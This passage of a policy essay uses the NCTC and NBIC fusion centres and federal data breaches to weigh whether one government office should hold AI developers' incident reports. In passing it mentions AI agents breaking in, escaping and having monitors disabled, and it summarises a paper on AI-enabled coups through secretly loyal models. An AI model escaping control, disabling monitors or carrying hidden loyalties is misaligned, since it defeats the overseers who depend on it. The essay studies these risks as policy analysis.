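On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. His bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about him roughly five weeks earlier.

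The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure. Much of the evidence is still classified, but the public summary shows roughly which agencies held which information.

| Who | What they had before the flight | Why it did not stop him |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The father's warning; embassy officers' advice to put the son on a watch list; a record of his valid US visa | A search failed to find the visa; the department left it to intelligence agencies to judge whether he was a threat |
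| CIA | A report of the father's warning; other reports related to the son | One office searched too narrowly and another did not search the right databases; the CIA sent out a key report only after the attack |
| NSA | Intelligence that partly identified him | The NSA did not nominate people for TIDE on partial identification |
| FBI | Relevant reports in its own systems | Someone had set up an analyst's computer profile wrongly, so she could not open them |
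| NCTC | Access to all the relevant reports; a basic TIDE record in his name | Nobody had the job of connecting them |

Embassy officials had recommended putting him on the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and in NCTC's watch-listing office decided that the evidence was too weak for any watch list and left him in TIDE. The evidence was thin because the watch-listing office normally processed only what other agencies sent, and nobody was responsible for adding to his record.

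Judging reports one at a time can hide a serious threat, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one person in 10,000 on a database is preparing an attack, and that a certain kind of report is 20 times as likely to appear about that person as about anybody else. One such report raises the odds to:

20 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.002, or a probability of about 0.2%

Three independent reports of equal strength raise them to:

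20 × 20 × 20 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.8, or a probability of about 44%

Three officials who each saw only one of the reports could all reasonably do nothing, even though an official who saw all three would want to keep the person off the plane.

### Whether the failure was one of sharing or analysis

Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the agencies had collected and shared the intelligence but failed to connect and understand it. The Senate Intelligence Committee mostly agreed. Twelve of its 14 points concern the handling of intelligence. By a rough count, three of these describe reports that did not reach the right people, and six describe people who failed to search for or connect reports they could access.

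Others thought Blair's account was too generous. After a closed hearing, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, said some CIA material and intercepted communications had never reached the right places. Two Republican members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, saw some of the same faults that investigators had found after 2001. Better sharing might well have helped, since the committee thought officers elsewhere could have made the connection if the CIA's report had not been delayed.

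For NCTC, though, lack of access is a poor explanation. Chambliss and Burr wrote that both NCTC and the CIA could see all the relevant reporting, and that either could have pieced it together. NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for combining the reporting. NCTC concentrated on broad assessments for senior officials, and its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats. No single office at NCTC examined the rest.

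Analysts at NCTC, the CIA and the NSA also expected al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen to attack American targets in Yemen, and paid less attention to signs that it might attack the United States. The important reports are much easier to pick out in hindsight. The committee acknowledged that they had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more urgent.

NCTC addressed the problem directly in 2010 by setting up teams to pursue less obvious leads. The government also added more names to the TIDE database, which had about 875,000 by 2013. Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother that April, had been in the database since 2011. A larger database is less likely to be missing a name, but it leaves analysts less time for each one.

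The same thing could happen to an AI centre that received thousands of near-miss reports. It would need to assign each report to a named analyst, who would have to search the centre's other records before closing the case. It would also need to search closed cases again when new evidence arrived. It should accept incomplete reports too. Under a rule like the NSA's in 2009, it might have left Hugging Face's first account of the July attack out of its database because the account gave no name.

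### NBIC and the limits of "best efforts"

Congress created NBIC within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2007 to combine data on human, animal and plant health, food and the environment, so that officials would notice dangerous outbreaks sooner. For example, if birds were dying in a county whose hospitals were seeing unusual cases of pneumonia, vets and doctors might each miss the connection.

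The law gave NBIC a large task but little power over the agencies that had the data. Those agencies were to use their "best efforts" to share information, connect their computers to NBIC's under rules that both sides accepted, and lend it staff. But the law did not name any agency that had to take part, and these duties applied only to those that signed an agreement with the centre. By July 2015, only half of NBIC's 14 partner departments and agencies had ever signed one with it or its parent office.

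For *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed and interviewed officials from 19 agencies and departments that worked with NBIC. Only five shared raw data with the centre, two regularly joined its daily call, and only three had lent it a dedicated member of staff, although NBIC was paying part of the cost.

The agencies often had good reasons for withholding data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gets much of its data from state and local governments under agreements that limit who else may see it. The CDC could remove personal details first, but for some data that took so long that the data was no longer useful. The Food and Drug Administration could not pass on companies' confidential information. One agency feared that sharing data too widely might harm farm exports. Officials at another worried that DHS, which also enforces the law,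 would pass health data to people who did not understand its context.

Some of the data did not exist, so more legal power over other agencies would not have filled the gaps. Water companies reported breaches of drinking-water standards to the federal government quarterly, not as they happened, and there was little information about disease in wild animals.

### Who found NBIC useful

GAO assessed NBIC's usefulness against Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which NBIC had adopted in its own strategy. Eleven of the 19 agencies had major responsibilities for detecting or monitoring disease. Eight of those 11 said NBIC did little or nothing to help them notice an outbreak, usually because they could get the same information faster from each other. Of all 19 agencies, 11 said NBIC did little or nothing to help with projection, which means showing them how an outbreak would develop.

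Agencies with smaller roles were more satisfied with NBIC. Five of the other eight said it gave them moderate or great help in understanding an outbreak. They lacked the staff to read everything, so a short summary in plain language saved them work. The same might be true of an AI centre: the NSA and CAISI would already know much of what it told them, while a state government or a hospital group with no AI specialists might depend on it.

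Thirteen of the 19 agencies called a national centre very or moderately important, but seven doubted that it could work. Officials from one agency pointed out that nobody had yet detected a large biological threat by combining data in this way. An NBIC official said that surveillance tools compare current figures with normal patterns, but a new disease has no known pattern, and people may not look in the right place until something else draws their attention.

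GAO set out five options without recommending one. Congress could give NBIC stronger rights to data and better tools for analysing it, put it in charge of coordinating disease surveillance across government, or pay it to develop new technology for everyone. It could also let NBIC continue with its existing plan, or repeal the law and perhaps give the job to another agency.

The first option fits NBIC's original purpose best, but it would probably have cost more than the centre's annual budget of $10 million to $13 million, and nobody knew whether the extra data would lead to earlier warnings. A coordinating role could have clashed with the White House's, which had its own procedure for convening agencies during biological emergencies. Five agencies were already unsure how that procedure differed from NBIC's. Repeal would have saved money, but a new host would have faced the same reluctance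 to share data.

### What NBIC managed without new powers

Eight years later, the findings were more positive. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) reports that officials from 11 of 12 federal agencies used NBIC's products, along with other sources, and that views of its written reports were generally favourable. Some officials said its work had been particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when little was known about the disease. NBIC had used flight data from the customs service to study how travellers might spread the virus.

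The centre had also found ways round some of the legal obstacles. Since 2017, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, had let authorised NBIC analysts use its medical data, with records grouped and patients' identities removed. The Interior Department gave NBIC access to a database of wildlife deaths and illness. Neither arrangement needed a new law, which is some evidence that a centre can achieve a fair amount without a legal right to data.

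The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In 2023 GAO chose agencies to interview partly because they knew NBIC's products or took part in its calls, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2015. CDC still could not share its raw data, so NBIC took figures from CDC's public websites. NBIC still had only three staff on loan. GAO also found that NBIC's plans lacked clear measures of performance, which made it hard to tell whether its work had helped anyone learn of an outbreak earlier, and by how much.

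NBIC's software collected about 15,000 public articles a day, or more than 400 for each of its roughly 36 employees and contractors. Software can sort the articles, but a large collection of news reports is a poor substitute for nonpublic hospital data. An AI centre that relied on published benchmark scores would have the same problem.

### NBIC since the closure of its parent office

In 2026 DHS broke up its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which had housed NBIC. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that the department dispersed the office's functions, money and staff, and that a coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led it. He expects the work to have much less influence as a result. That could matter to NBIC because the assistant secretary had chaired its advisory board, where other departments had representatives of similar rank. An earlier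 reorganisation had eliminated NBIC's previous parent office, the Office of Health Affairs.

NBIC seems to have survived. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, published on 30 July 2026, still lists it as a part of DHS responsible for combining data from health surveillance systems across government. But nearly two decades after Congress created NBIC, the 18 experts GAO convened in 2025 said that no central authority had the power to direct disease surveillance across agencies. They suggested a new leadership group. They thought it would have more authority in the White House, while putting it in a department might protect it from political change but leave it weaker. Congress would face much the same choice in deciding where to put an AI centre.

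Agencies do some of their most useful combining of data without a fusion centre. CDC used the Agriculture Department's records of bird flu in livestock to choose where to look for human cases. When it saw unusual flu activity near infected herds, it asked state or local officials to investigate. CDC had a specific question, knew which data would help and could act on the answer. Health officials still rely heavily on what they call "astute clinicians", doctors who notice something odd and report it by phone. Their calls can arrive before surveillance data.

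Poultry farmers have a financial reason to report bird flu early, because the Agriculture Department pays them for birds that officials destroy to stop an outbreak but not for birds that the disease has already killed. Officials could give AI developers a similar incentive by reducing penalties for incidents they report within a day of discovery, and making the reduction smaller with each further day of delay.

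### What an AI centre could take from the comparison

NCTC had seconded staff, a legal right to data, and senior officials who wanted its work. NBIC had few seconded staff and little right to data, and the agencies it most needed to help often had better sources. All three advantages probably matter, but a comparison of only two centres cannot show how much. NCTC also works on a subject that presidents follow closely, and it deals with people who are trying to hide. The public evidence also differs. The Senate investigated NCTC because of one high-profile failure, and NCTC's successes are mostly secret, whereas GAO asked NBIC's partners what they thought of its everyday work.

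The 2009 case is stronger evidence for a narrower conclusion, that access to information does not help if nobody is responsible for using it. An AI centre should therefore decide who will follow up minor reports before it asks for more of them. NBIC's experience suggests that the centre should also ask the agencies it will serve which questions they cannot already answer.

Even with NCTC's legal access to other agencies' files, an AI centre would learn mainly about foreign programmes. NCTC's files come from agencies that intercept messages, recruit spies and investigate suspects, but no federal agency has comparable files on American AI developers. To get information on those developers, the centre would first need reporting duties or inspectors.

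## The risks of holding the information in one office

A centre with such duties or inspectors would hold the private records of about five competing companies in one place. Its files might include test scores for unreleased models, transcripts of agents' break-ins and descriptions of how each company protects its weights. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal these files, and a rival developer might too. Companies might tell the centre less because they fear what officials could do with the information, and officials might misuse or misread it.

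### Theft

Hackers have already breached a US government archive that mattered as much to foreign spies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), whose present director is one of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders, held security clearance forms, which ask about debts, drug use and foreign contacts. In June 2015 OPM disclosed that hackers had reached the personal data of more than four million federal employees. A month later it said they had also reached the data of about 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks. Investigators found that the hackers had also taken 5.6 million people's fingerprints, according to SecurityWeek (2016).

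The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) learned in March 2014 that someone was in its network. Its staff watched the intruder for two months before shutting them out, but by then a second intruder had got in with a contractor's login. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the committee's Republican staff, concludes that the theft was preventable and that OPM's leaders failed to heed repeated warnings from the agency's inspector general. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that traces of hackers in the network go back to 2012 and that, because OPM kept poor logs, nobody will ever know for certain which documents they took.

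A smaller breach at CISA is closer to what an AI centre would face, because the files came from companies. Chemical plants had told CISA which dangerous chemicals they held, where their defences were weak and how they guarded their sites. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an Ivanti appliance connected to the system that held this information and installed a tool for running commands on the appliance. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, CISA had encrypted all the files, and its investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied any of them or got beyond the appliance. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse six months earlier, so CISA could no longer require companies to submit security plans, but it still stored the plans it had already collected.

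CISA (2024) notified the companies in a letter dated 20 June, 146 days after it detected the intrusion. Journalists had reported the incident in March (The Record, *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). OpenAI's known delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, also counted from detection, was 29 days. CISA had an excuse, since it found no evidence of theft, but a centre that demands prompt notice from developers should promise them prompt notice of intrusions into its own systems.

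Several more federal breaches became public in November 2026. The table draws on *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter) and *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes).

| System | What it holds | What the reports establish |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force's Cloud One | Personnel, logistics, munitions and air defence applications | Hackers reached the controls of the platform; no confirmed theft |
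| Open-source analysis system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Public and purchased data | The breach exposed some unclassified information; no confirmed culprit |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Police information about suspects | President Trump appeared to confirm a hack; the FBI is investigating |
| Agriculture Department | Internal applications | An incident put some of them out of action |

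Sources disagree about the severity of a breach of Cloud One, a US Air Force cloud system. One unnamed source told Reuters that it was "a big deal", while another, in Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe*, called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified system. Neither claim is easy to check. The timing is more worrying, because the hackers got in early in 2026 and the Air Force found them only during an upgrade in the autumn. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) quotes Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former software chief, as saying that detection should take minutes. He has criticised the Air Force since he resigned in 2021, so he is not a neutral judge, but taking months to detect a breach is still slow.

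The breach at the spy agencies matters more to the Force, because its chairman runs one of them. Even public data can be sensitive once analysts have worked on it. A cybersecurity adviser quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* said that analysts' searches can reveal a government's priorities and blind spots. Someone who read an AI centre's search history might learn which developer it suspected without opening any company files.

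There are no public reports that hackers reached classified information in these cases, which is a good reason to keep developers' most sensitive files on a classified network. But a centre has to receive reports from companies and send warnings to hospitals, so it must do some of its work on unclassified networks. In July 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, disclosed a breach of an unclassified contracting website. Sources said the breach had exposed companies' proprietary designs, according to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*. Insiders have also copied files from classified networks, as Edward Snowden did at the NSA in 2013.

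AI developers' secrets are already at risk before the government sees them. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. A central archive would add another target, since the companies would keep their original copies, and a thief inside the centre could get every developer's secrets rather than one company's.

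### One archive or five

Splitting the files between several offices changes the size of a likely loss. Suppose that each archive has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and that a breach exposes everything in it. With a single archive, the chance of losing everything is 5%. With five independent archives, each holding a fifth of the files, the chances of losing something and of losing everything are:

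1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003, or about one in 3.2 million

| Arrangement | Some loss in a year | Everything lost in a year | Some loss within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One archive | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Five independent archives, a fifth of the files in each | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million | 92% |
| The same five, with one shared weakness | 19% | 1% | 88% |
| Five complete copies | 23% | 23% | 92% |

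The 5% rate is an assumption. The government runs thousands of systems, so a handful of known breaches in a year would suggest a lower rate for an ordinary system, but an archive of AI secrets would attract much better attackers.

Splitting the files among several archives does not reduce the average loss. If five archives each hold a fifth of the files and each has a 5% annual risk of losing them, 5% of the files are lost in an average year, the same as with one archive. Splitting makes a total loss very rare, but small losses become common. This is worthwhile if most of the harm would come from someone combining the files, for instance if a foreign government could use five companies' records to work out the quickest route to the frontier, though it does not help the developer whose files were in the archive that failed.

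The risks to the five archives may also not be independent. If a flaw in software that all five offices use opens every archive in one year out of 100, while each archive's total risk stays at 5%, the chance of losing everything rises from one in 3.2 million to 1% (third row of the table). Such flaws are common. SC Media reports that attacks through Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 hit more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Keeping the archives in separate buildings would not guarantee independence either. Some of the personnel records that OPM lost were in a data centre run by the Interior Department, according to the House Oversight Committee.

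The last row matters most in practice, because governments usually share information by copying it. Under the October 2026 practices, a developer sends the same report to CAISSI and the NSA. If each complete copy has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least one is almost 10%, and every further recipient raises it.

Dividing the reports among separate offices makes it harder for analysts to connect them. If reports go to five offices at random, two reports about the same fault have a one in five chance of reaching the same office, and three have a one in 25 chance. Officials had trouble connecting the reports about the 2009 airline bomber even though NCTC could open all of them. Splitting the files by type would be better. Analysts need to compare incidents, so descriptions of incidents should stay together. They rarely need the plans that show how a company guards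 its model weights, so those could be held elsewhere.

One well-protected archive may be safer than five poorly protected ones. If the government has enough good security staff to protect a single site and cut its yearly risk to 2%, the average loss is less than half that of five offices that each face a 5% risk.

### Why companies might keep quiet

Officials who want reports from developers have given developers reasons to be careful. Emil Michael, who is designing the Force's reporting process, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that at its first meeting the Force set up committees on reporting and response and on law enforcement and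 accountability. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the Justice Department's new task force would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton.

Pressure of this kind may well get companies to answer questions that officials already know to ask, but it is less likely to get them to volunteer something officials have never heard of. The Force's November advice on liability offers little reassurance, since it seems to protect the victims of attacks and not the developers.

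American aviation dealt with a similar problem by sending reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

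The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, began a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), while the FAA paid for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

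1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends it in, and two analysts read it within five working days.
2. If it describes a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details, and combines reports about the same event.
4. NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name and address, which serves as proof of filing, and removes everything else that could identify the person.
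5. The coded record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from some 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

The FAA makes two promises in return. Its regulations bar it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, as NASA (2016) sets out. It also waives the penalty for a violation it learns of in some other way, provided that:

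- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported it within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

This lets some negligent people escape penalties, because an inadvertent mistake can also be a careless one, and a pilot who posts a form in time may keep a licence that the FAA would otherwise have suspended. But the exclusions remove the worst cases, and the FAA can still record the violation, which rules out another waiver for five years. By giving up some minor penalties, the agency learns of thousands of hazards that it would otherwise miss. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents this has prevented, but people would be unlikely to send more than 100,000 reports a year to a system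 they distrusted.

The ten-day rule works well when applied to the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police within ten days of detection, but OpenAI took longer to notify Australia. The phrase "should have been aware" matters even more. Under it, an official could ask whether a competent company would have found the Philadelphia tip sooner than Anthropic did, so a company would gain little by not looking.

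Other parts of the system would need to change. The most serious break-ins might count as accidents or crimes, so immunity would mostly cover near-misses. The five-year condition suits a pilot, but a company running thousands of agents could lose its protection in the first week. Removing names would protect the developers' thousands of employees more than the developers themselves. An engineer could report a disabled monitor to a neutral office, which would pass on the fault and the company's name but not the engineer's.

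### Misuse and favouritism

An official who can read every developer's files could help one company and damage another. He could leak a disfavoured company's poor test result a week before it sells shares, or tell a favoured one what its competitor is about to release. Nobody has publicly shown that an American official has done this with a developer's confidential reports, but several events of 2025 and 2026 make the worry reasonable.

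The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of the company's models, and Anthropic is fighting the label in court. Michael is the department's chief technology officer. If Anthropic reports through a process that he designs and controls, it may be describing its worst mistakes to its opponent in a lawsuit.

The government also has commercial interests. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, and reports on computing power would show which chips every developer was buying. Earlier that year Elon Musk ran the AI developer xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff got access to data at many federal agencies. If a central AI archive had existed then, he might have been able to see other developers' files.

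Companies also have reasons to seek favours. Engadget points to technology companies' donations towards Trump's White House ballroom and their need for government contracts. Its article is hostile to both sides, and a donation does not prove that anybody received a favour. But an official who wanted to reward a donor could give it a rival's secrets, and the rival might never find out.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the much worse possibility that advanced AI could replace the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation has always been needed to seize power illegally. It describes three ways this might happen. A leader could staff the government or army with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that institutions later rely on. Or a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable systems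 and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

A watch office would be well placed to help officials gain private access to a powerful model. Its director might be the first outsider to learn that a developer had a model capable of breaking into military networks. If the director told only the President, the two could arrange private access before Congress or the courts knew the model existed. The director could also discover during a test that a model was secretly loyal to someone, and not report it.

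Keeping the government ignorant would not remove the danger, because company executives can use the same three methods, and they learn of a new model first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about executives as well as heads of state, and want more government oversight of frontier developers, with technical expertise in both the executive branch and the legislature. This seems right, because the danger comes from one small group having information that nobody else has, whether that group works in the White House or in San Francisco. The remedy is to inform people who answer to somebody else, although the extra copies make the information easier to steal.

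### Mistakes that nobody can challenge

If only one office has the evidence, nobody outside can show that the office has misread it. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought they suited ordinary artillery rockets better. The intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and recorded the disagreement. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

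The mistake happened even though a second office had the right answer, which weakens the case as evidence for splitting the work. But a single office would have lost the objection and the written record of it. The Energy Department could object only because it had the technical details of the tubes, and Congress could later find out who had been right because the department had objected in writing.

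An AI centre might wrongly accept that an agent's escape was an operational fault, as Anthropic first did with its own incidents in July 2026, or it might mistake a fault for an escape and press a company to withdraw a harmless product. Requiring two offices to agree on every judgement would be slow and might produce wording too vague to act on. The centre could instead issue urgent warnings alone, while a small team outside it received the same evidence and wrote its own assessment within a week. Five analysts, at the CNAS plan's $342,000 each, would cost $1.7 million a year, about 3% of that plan's budget.

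The team's reports would need to go to people who were required to respond. OPM's inspector general warned about the agency's security for years before the theft. An office that controls the evidence can also hide its mistakes. The House Oversight Committee found that OPM misled the public about the damage and made false statements to Congress.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Split custody** works best if no office can open the most sensitive files alone. The centre could store them in encrypted form while another agency kept the keys. If each agency has a 5% yearly risk of theft and the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets both the files and the keys is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. CISA's intruder in 2024 could not reach the encryption keys, which is probably one reason the breach did so little damage. This arrangement slows access, because someone at the second agency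 has to respond, even at night. It also doesn't stop an analyst from leaking a file they already have open.

The second holder could be outside government. Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could hold the minor reports and remove employees' names, as NASA does for pilots. But if the developers paid for it and appointed its board, it would be less independent than NASA, and each developer would worry about what the others could see.

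**Minimal collection** protects information by leaving it out of the archive, but it can backfire. CISA explains that it had no authority to collect contact details for the people whom chemical plants had submitted for terrorist vetting, so after the intrusion it had to ask the plants to warn them. Discarding too much would also prevent analysts from searching old transcripts again once they know what to look for.

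One compromise is to leave the full transcripts with the developer, under a legal duty to preserve them, and give the centre only a summary and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. If the centre later needed the transcript, it could recalculate the hash to check whether the file had been altered. It would still depend on the developer to hand the file over, and it could not use the hash to tell whether the transcript was complete when the hash was made. A limit on how long the centre could keep everything else would address the problem with the chemical plants' plans, which stayed on CISA's system after the programme had ended.

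**Access logs** record who opened which file. They would help to identify an official who passed a developer's secrets to a rival, and to establish what was taken after a theft. They need to be kept in a separate system, because an intruder who can edit them can erase his traces. The logs are also sensitive, for the same reason as the spy agencies' search histories. They may discourage useful work if analysts expect to have to justify every speculative search, the kind that might have found the 2009 bomber in time. Reviewers should therefore look for unusual patterns, such as one person downloading a single company's files without an assigned case.

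**An inspector general** can read those logs and investigate complaints from companies, but can only recommend changes. The office is also poorly protected from dismissals. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. Congress could reduce the risk by also giving its own Government Accountability Office a right to inspect the centre.

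**Reports to Congress** bring in people whom the president cannot dismiss. They may be more useful than usual from January 2027, since Engadget reports that the November elections produced Democratic majorities. But Congress can be slow to get answers. When the House Oversight Committee investigated the OPM breach, OPM at one point sent more than 175 pages of visitor logs with almost everything blacked out. The government's cyber response team, since absorbed into CISA, took nearly four months to supply some 350 pages. A law could avoid this by setting deadlines and entitling named committees to complete copies.

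Copies held by Congress would be at risk as well. In November 2025 hackers broke into the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, and may have read its messages to lawmakers' offices. Lyngaas (2025), in *Congressional Budget Office hacked, China suspected in breach*, reported that officials suspected Chinese state-backed hackers. Members of Congress could instead read the most sensitive material in a guarded room at the centre. That would prevent remote theft from Congress, but busy members would read less of the material.

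Public summaries let outsiders notice if the centre is doing nothing, or doing something it shouldn't. But there are so few developers that a summary of incidents could easily identify the company involved, and it could also show an attacker which weakness to try. Figures about the centre itself are safer to publish. Every quarter, it could state how many reports it received, how long it took to warn those affected, and how often it gave developers' information to anyone outside the centre, such as prosecutors or the Pentagon. Developers could then use the centre's record, as well as its promises, to judge whether the information they reported was likely to reach people who could use it against them.
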